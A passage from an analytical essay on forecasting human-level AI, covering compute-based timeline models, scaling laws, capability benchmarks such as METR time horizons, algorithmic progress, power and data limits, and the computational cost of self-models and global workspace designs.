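The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest seems to come from the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. Their forecasts of company spending and the price of computation were close.

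Alexander treats the difference between GPT-3's training run and human-level AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, the time needed to cover it is:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Starting from 2020, the first yearly growth rate gives a date of about 2042 and the second about 2032. The ten-year difference comes from the growth rate alone, since both forecasts assume a mind needs the same amount of computation.

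Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she assumed a low rate of growth and partly because she capped the total gain from better methods, at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. If methods improved threefold a year, they would reach that cap in a little over six years. Physical compute would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes about 16 years at 3.6-fold a year and leads to 2036.

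Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI because nobody could test improvements on a system that didn't exist yet, so she assumed a halving every two to three and a half years. But matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019, and later research found much faster gains on harder goals. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

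Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing that the algorithmic figure was based on little research. With two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for important quantities that were uncertain and could change over time. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers typical.

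In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten review, one reader suggested instead that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithmic figure had been right. The reader noted that she gave about five reasons for shortening her timeline in 2022, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. So she did have other ways to reach an earlier date. Another commenter replied that she had very little evidence on algorithms to choose from, and that even rounding the figure up would have left the forecast much too late. Nobody can test what Cotra would have done with better data, but the arithmetic mostly supports the reply. With the study's 16 months unchanged, effective compute grows about 4.7-fold a year and takes 18 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude.

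### How good is the corrected forecast?

According to Alexander, Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, but Crox also changed the model's training requirement. The new growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040, in the version of the model he started from, to late 2034. He also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted was hard to ground in data. Much of the improvement therefore came from a judgement about what AI could already do, which is a different kind of evidence from a hardware trend.

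The growth rates aren't settled either. Epoch's figures combine measurements from 2020 to 2025 with projections based on companies' plans. To cover twelve orders of magnitude in 12 years, physical compute must grow about three-million-fold, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to about 3 × 10^29. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found compute growth mostly on pace, but estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress, however, could be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models that match abilities others have already reached.

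### Can biology constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected to the whole method in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. Engineers could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, and someone who calculated the engine power needed by the methods of 1900 would have learned little about when engineers would succeed. If researchers build intelligence that works unlike a brain, the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much computation they need.

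Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect human-level AI before Cotra's date in the 2050s. If existing methods were going to take that long, people would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones and would probably find them.

Karnofsky accepted much of the criticism but still defended the method. He contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out factors that everyone knows matter, so it can't identify the most likely year. Karnofsky thought it could still show which probabilities were reasonable:

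| Transformative AI by | His estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

His argument for 2060 was that developers would by then be "swimming in compute". They would be able to afford training runs as large as almost anyone thought necessary and would have had forty years to solve the other problems.

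Hardware-based forecasts are better at limiting how late transformative AI is likely to arrive than how early. If developers have more compute than even pessimists think they need, a lack of compute can't explain a long further delay. But an early date remains possible, because a better method could reduce the amount needed. Karnofsky recognised this possibility but saw no particular reason to expect such a breakthrough within fifteen years. His upper limit of 50 per cent on the probability of transformative AI by 2036 now looks too low, since the corrected version of Davidson's model gives a date around 2030.

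Yudkowsky can point out that a model whose answer moves from the 2050s to about 2030 after a few corrections did little to narrow down the date. Cotra's defenders can reply that the new paradigm he predicted hasn't been needed so far, since progress has come mainly from larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, as she assumed. Alexander notes one unexpected change, around 2024, when companies began letting models do much more computation before answering and the length of the tasks they could finish started growing faster. He doesn't think this was the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. That is a matter of judgement, but he seems right, because the new models are still neural networks trained with large amounts of compute.

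### Which computer sets the clock?

A forecast that dates human-level AI by the arrival of brain-level hardware depends on which hardware counts. The largest supercomputer passed Moravec's 10^14 in 2005, a single chip costing about $10,000 did so by 2020, and a $999 graphics card did so by 2024. Broad language abilities, which arrived with GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, therefore came at least fifteen years after the supercomputer passed the threshold, at about the same time as the $10,000 chip, and slightly before the graphics card. Neither model was human-level in every respect, so even the closest match is between a brain's speed and only some of its abilities.

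Moravec recalled that AI researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS for decades, because their budgets fell as fast as computing power became cheaper. In the 1990s their machines improved, reaching 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, and robots began to drive long distances. This is some of the best evidence that hardware matters, since abilities improved when researchers got faster computers rather than when those computers first existed. But Moravec had argued for this view since the 1970s, and researchers were also improving their methods as their computers got faster.

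The date when a $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing power is a poor guide to when anyone can develop a mind. At 10^14 FLOP/s, such a computer would need about 160,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. The first human-level system will almost certainly come from a large cluster. The $1,000 date is a better guide to when ordinary people could run a copy at home, if it fits in memory.

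Large clusters, however, passed the old thresholds long ago. The original Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, could perform roughly 10^20 FLOP/s, a million times Moravec's figure and a thousand times the top of Bostrom's range. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* now lists Colossus's successor, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. If matching the brain's speed were enough to produce a mind soon afterwards, somebody should have built one years ago.

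Training compute gives a better match. The largest runs passed a human lifetime's 10^24 FLOP between GPT-3 and GPT-4, just as language models were becoming useful for a wide range of work. But this is a single match, and with so many possible thresholds, at least one was likely to fall in the right years. It also gives no reason to expect a sudden change at 10^24 FLOP. Models improved both before and after that point, which fits a gradual relationship between compute and ability better than a threshold.

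## Does more computation keep producing more ability?

Researchers can measure the effect of extra compute by training a series of language models of different sizes and plotting how the error falls. A formula fitted to these results is called a scaling law. The error it predicts, called the loss, is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next in a text. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, but it falls slowly, and it isn't a measure of intelligence.

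### Two scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same proportion. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

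"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also covers how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. For ten times the compute, it recommends a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. The large models of the time followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they used early stages of training, which made large models trained briefly look better than they were. DeepMind tested the new rule by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion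 tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests than the company's earlier Gopher, which took about as much compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP because, for each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations.

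For a fixed compute budget, more parameters (N) mean fewer training tokens (D). The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point a little more compute reduces the loss equally whether it goes into parameters or data. If α and β are about the same, N and D both grow with the square root of compute, and the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter.

The published constants didn't quite match this conclusion. They implied that a model with Gopher's computing budget should have 40 billion parameters, not the 70 billion DeepMind gave Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and fitted the formula again. The first fit had apparently stopped before reaching the best values.

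| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The new constants support equal growth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold up.

### What ten times the compute buys

Starting from Chinchilla and using the corrected constants, each tenfold increase in compute allows about 3.16 times the parameters and 3.16 times the tokens. The formula then gives:

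| Training compute, FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable error, so halving that error takes about 50 times the compute. The absolute gains shrink, with the first tenfold increase lowering the loss by 0.053 and the third by only 0.023, even though the third adds a hundred times as much compute. Developers can keep getting equal proportional gains only if they keep multiplying the compute they use.

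The last row also extrapolates far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits their data well overall, but predicts large runs from small ones less accurately as the difference in compute grows.

A small drop in loss can hide a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token in those cases from 10 to 90 per cent. Its average loss falls by ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002, a small fraction of the drop that the first tenfold increase in the table produces. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and common names could lower the loss by the same amount. The scaling laws therefore show that more compute keeps improving prediction, but researchers need other measures to find out which abilities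 improve as a result.

### Measuring ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. It estimates the models' scores and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

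Progress on the index hasn't slowed. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and its later analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate this, METR times human experts on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of its success rate against task length to find where it falls to 50 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes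 for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic.

The last of these is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops to a half, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, which made the trend look steeper.

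In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, but the doubling time is close to earlier estimates of about four months.

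Whether this progress is steady or explosive depends on the unit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the horizon, so the same progress is a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can show which description is right, because none has units that always represent the same amount of ability. Such a scale is needed to show that progress is speeding up or stalling, but not to show that a newer model is better than an older one.

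Individual benchmarks have an even lower ceiling. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, and the best model then solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch found errors in many of FrontierMath's problems and published a corrected set of 43 for the tier in June 2026. Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. The benchmark can no longer show whether the next model is better.

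A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath problems and to most of METR's original tasks. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants.

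Results from everyday work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task step by step) completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that extrapolations from benchmarks overestimate these lengths by 33 and 41 times.

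Part of the difference comes from who was timed. An expert who knows a company's code may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed, so the same task counts as shorter. Real tasks are also vaguer and more closely tied to other work. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Still, the agents' success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months, so the gains aren't confined to benchmarks.

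### Three ways to spend compute

The scaling laws cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. A trained model can also use more compute when it runs by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 models combined reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning in September 2024, and companies call o1's successors "reasoning models".

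Epoch AI finds that the best models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since then, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. Reasoning seems to account for more than half of the recent pace. Its true share is probably smaller, because companies stopped putting their best work into models that don't reason.

The effects of reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning are hard to separate because the first teaches a model to use the second. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate them using two charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Increasing run-time compute about a hundredfold raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match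 the larger gain. His estimate is based on two charts for one early model on one test, and later methods may be more efficient.

Users can adjust run-time compute in current models, so its effect is visible. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tests GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels, from low to max, using the same trained network each time. At max, Astra matches the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third as many tokens, so the amount of reasoning doesn't determine the result either.

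GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute failing to predict ability. Researchers at Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. They thought OpenAI had found it quicker to do more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than to pre-train another very large one. Yet Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about as large as the frontier's average gain in a year.

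The case doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. When reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute, a company could increase it many times over and barely change the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, increasing it further requires a larger total. For this reason, Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Vellum, a software vendor, describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training run so far, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

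The software around a model can matter as much as any of this. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tests how efficiently a system learns new rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs. The gap between Astra's two scores supports him on the importance of such software. But no model reached 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and the adapted software can't explain the large rise to 62.7 per cent on neutral software.

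### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, largely because they measure different things. The lowest come from studies of pre-training. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. That estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers do after pre-training.

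Epoch's Rosetta Stone analysis uses benchmark scores, which include those later stages. It estimates how much of frontier models' progress came from more training compute and attributes the rest to software. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. The result depends on good figures for training compute, which companies rarely publish, and the analysis counts better data and extra run-time reasoning as software.

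MIRI's figure of a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly reduction in the computation needed for an ability applies only to companies catching up with a leader. A follower knows that the goal is attainable and roughly how the leader reached it. It can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which takes much less computation than discovering the same skills from scratch. At a 60-fold reduction, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP one year would take less than 2 × 10^24 the next. Such a rate predicts well how soon an existing ability will need little computation, but it predicts poorly how soon new abilities will appear, because a company at the frontier has no leader to copy.

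All these rates are based on the assumption that better methods give the same multiplier at any scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in 2025. Earlier work had estimated that better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but when Gundlach's team removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with scale.

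Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small compute budget, but above it the old design needs x^1.2 times that budget to match the new one at x times. The new design then uses about 4 times less compute (1000^0.2) at a thousand times the starting budget, and about 16 times less at a million times. Someone who tested both only on small models would see little reason to adopt the new design. The advantage of Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's recommendation also grows with the budget. By the corrected formula, a model with the right balance could have reached Gopher's loss with less than half of Gopher's compute.

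This weakens the distinction between hardware and ideas that McCarthy and Moravec argued over. Some of the best ideas of the past decade proved useful only because researchers had the compute to use them, and might have been hard to recognise without it. It also means that measured algorithmic progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing.

Ability can also grow faster without faster growth in computation. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted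 most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and some of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

### Is scaling enough?

The best-known case for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods of search and learning that could use more computation eventually did better. Many people see the success of language models as another example.

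In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this objection, since models now learn from the results of their attempts, though mostly before release. It is less clear whether they can keep learning afterwards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and concluded that they struggle to learn from the experience. However, when using OpenAI's adapted software, Astra solved ARC-AGI-3's games in about half as many actions per level as people did. Those games are closed and follow fixed rules, so the result is better evidence for quick learning within a puzzle than for the lasting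 learning Sutton has in mind.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling, and that research ideas were now the limit again. He doubted that a hundred times more compute would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. The evidence from the year since then is mixed. Scores kept rising at least as fast as before, without a widely known new paradigm, but the failures on judgement look like the poor generalisation he described. iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so ideas still mattered even if a lack of them wasn't holding progress back.

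Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He argues that reinforcement learning could grow enormously at little cost because it started from a small base, which can happen only once, while run-time reasoning has to be paid for every time someone uses the model. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's.

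No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but Ord's date hasn't arrived yet. The costs he worries about are rising quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. People can buy a lot of ability this way for valuable work, but they can't keep multiplying their spending for long.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said again in September 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. One of his earlier arguments was that errors accumulate. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake at each token, its chance of getting through 10,000 tokens is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In practice, models do finish tasks of many hours, largely because most mistakes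 are reversible. Models can run their code, detect failures and try again. His broader claim is harder to test, since high scores on mathematics and programming don't show that a model understands the physical world.

Marcus points out that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that METR's graph concerns software rather than general intelligence. Both points are fair, but they concern how much ability the models have rather than whether it is increasing. The 80 per cent horizons he prefers have also been growing.

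The evidence favours continued returns to compute, provided that developers also find new ways to use it. The index for models without reasoning suggests that progress since 2024 would have been considerably slower if developers had only kept enlarging pre-training. The evidence does not yet show that the same approach will produce general intelligence, because the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer.

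### Power, chips and data

Multiplying compute eventually runs into physical limits. A rough calculation shows how close power is to being one. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, that is enough for about 470,000 chips. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, used at 40 per cent of their peak for 100 days, they would perform:

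470,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

The path to human-level AI in 2032 described earlier would require about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times as much. With the same chips and schedule, the run would draw about 95 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average American electricity use. Chips have been getting about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Five years of improvement at that rate would cut the draw to less than 18 gigawatts, and making the run twice as long would halve that. Even the halved figure is several times the power of any existing AI site, although a company could spread the work over many sites if the connections between them were fast enough.

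In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that companies could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with power as the tightest limit. It estimated that chip production would allow about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, limited mainly by the capacity to package chips and make their fast memory. Both estimates depend on investors paying for the expansion. The same chips also run finished models, so heavy use of run-time reasoning leaves fewer for training.

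Text may run short sooner. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 50 trillion parameters on 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate already allows for repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes eventually disappears. Companies also often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and this uses up text faster.

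Images, video and model-written text can add to the supply of training data. So can reinforcement learning, because a model produces its own training material each time it attempts a problem. A computer can cheaply check millions of attempts at a proof or a program. But for tasks such as choosing a research direction, somebody has to judge the results, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

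## What does self-awareness cost in computation?

Vinge's argument is about a self-aware machine, but none of the estimates so far counts the computation needed for self-awareness separately. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) gave a rough estimate of it. He predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each with 20 to 50 times the computing power of the one before.

| Generation | MIPS | Comparable animal | What the robot could do |
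|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | Lizard | Simple chores, exactly as programmed |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Learn from success and failure |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearse actions in a simulation of its world and itself |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Reason abstractly and generalise |

A second-generation robot would learn slowly because it would have to try things out in reality. If it could grip a cup from above or below, it would gradually favour the grip that worked better. A third-generation robot would first try both grips in a simulation that covered physical facts such as weight and texture, cultural facts such as where a thing belongs, and psychological facts such as what people and robots want. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself. It might answer that it set them out because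 it enjoys pleasing its owner, who likes eating by candlelight.

Moravec called this a kind of consciousness. He describes a self-model that the robot can use to explain its actions. The explanation would also count as introspection if the simulated motives matched what actually drove the robot's behaviour. Neither the self-model nor this kind of introspection requires the robot to have experiences.

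Moravec's figure of 5 million MIPS is a poor guide to how much computation the self-model alone would need. He based it on a loose comparison with animals, without designing a simulator and counting its operations. Most of the computation would presumably go into simulating the house and the people in it, since the robot is only one object among many.

Moravec's timetable also shows the risk of using such figures to predict dates. He expected the first generation perhaps by 2010. By his account, high-end personal computers had reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000 and computing power was doubling every year, so 5,000 MIPS was less than three years away. But in 2010 nobody was selling a robot that could do almost any simple chore. The third generation's 5 million MIPS is 5 × 10^12 instructions a second, and a $999 graphics card from 2024 performs about twenty times as many operations. Moravec thought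 the simulators would take thousands of programmers to develop, so faster chips alone would not be enough.

### Sharing information through a small store

Researchers have since built small systems with features that some theories connect to awareness, which lets them see what those features add to the computation. One is the global workspace, a design from cognitive science in which specialised modules compete to place content in a small shared store that all of them can read. Supporters of global workspace theory think people are conscious of whatever is in the store.

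Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built this design into neural networks. In an ordinary transformer, every piece of the input exchanges information with every other piece. Goyal and colleagues treated each piece as a module and gave the network a store with a few slots. At each stage, the network compares every module with every slot to decide what to write. It then compares them again to decide what each module reads. With n modules and m slots, the number of comparisons is:

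all-to-all exchange: n × n

shared store: 2 × n × m

If the number of slots, m, stays fixed, doubling the number of modules quadruples the comparisons needed for all-to-all exchange but only doubles those needed with a store. In one of the paper's tasks, the network received a 64-by-64-pixel image cut into 256 patches. All-to-all exchange among 256 modules takes 65,536 comparisons, while a store with, say, eight slots takes 4,096. With eight slots, the two methods take the same number of comparisons at 16 modules, and the store takes more in smaller networks. With ten modules, for example, it takes 160 comparisons, while all-to-all exchange takes 100.

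The networks with a store also performed somewhat better. They learned to recognise equilateral triangles faster and more accurately than ordinary transformers. When tracking a hidden object through a video, the best of them was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 70.8 per cent for the ordinary transformer, a difference within the margin of error. On pairs of Atari video games learned one after the other, a network of ten modules typically scored 11 to 13 per cent higher with a store than without one.

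The clearest result came from a task in which the network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls:

| How modules communicate | How well the network separates the balls (higher is better) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Store with 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Store with 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Store with 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Store with 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
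| Store with 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Two slots are too few, and with ten almost all of the benefit disappears. Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten as evidence that a narrow channel helps by forcing modules to pass on only what matters. Because the benefit depends on the number of slots, designers have to find the right number for each task, and each number they try requires another training run.

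A store of this kind contains nothing about the network itself, so it isn't a self-model and doesn't provide introspection. If global workspace theory is true, the store is relevant to phenomenal consciousness, and the structure that produces experience would also reduce the computation a large network needs. The experiments can't test the theory because they measured only how well the networks did their tasks.

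### Networks that predict themselves

Self-models do represent the system, and the simplest ones take little computation. A robot with a model of its own body can calculate what a movement will do instead of running slow, expensive physical trials. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that planned in this way with robots that learned their task directly. The self-model's advantage grew with the number of independent ways a robot could move, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.90), so a simple machine gains little from modelling itself.

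Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked at what happens inside a network that learns to predict its own activity. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort small colour photographs and tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They added extra outputs that had to predict the activations (the values of the network's internal units) in one or more layers. Training then minimised a combined error:

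total error = w_c × classification error + w_s × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Training can lower the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

The networks did become simpler. The connection strengths in their final layer varied less, and they effectively used fewer parameters, according to one estimate. In most cases, giving self-prediction more weight made the networks simpler still. Accuracy barely changed on digits and photographs and rose slightly on film reviews. But the digit networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units largely failed to learn their main task when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or more.

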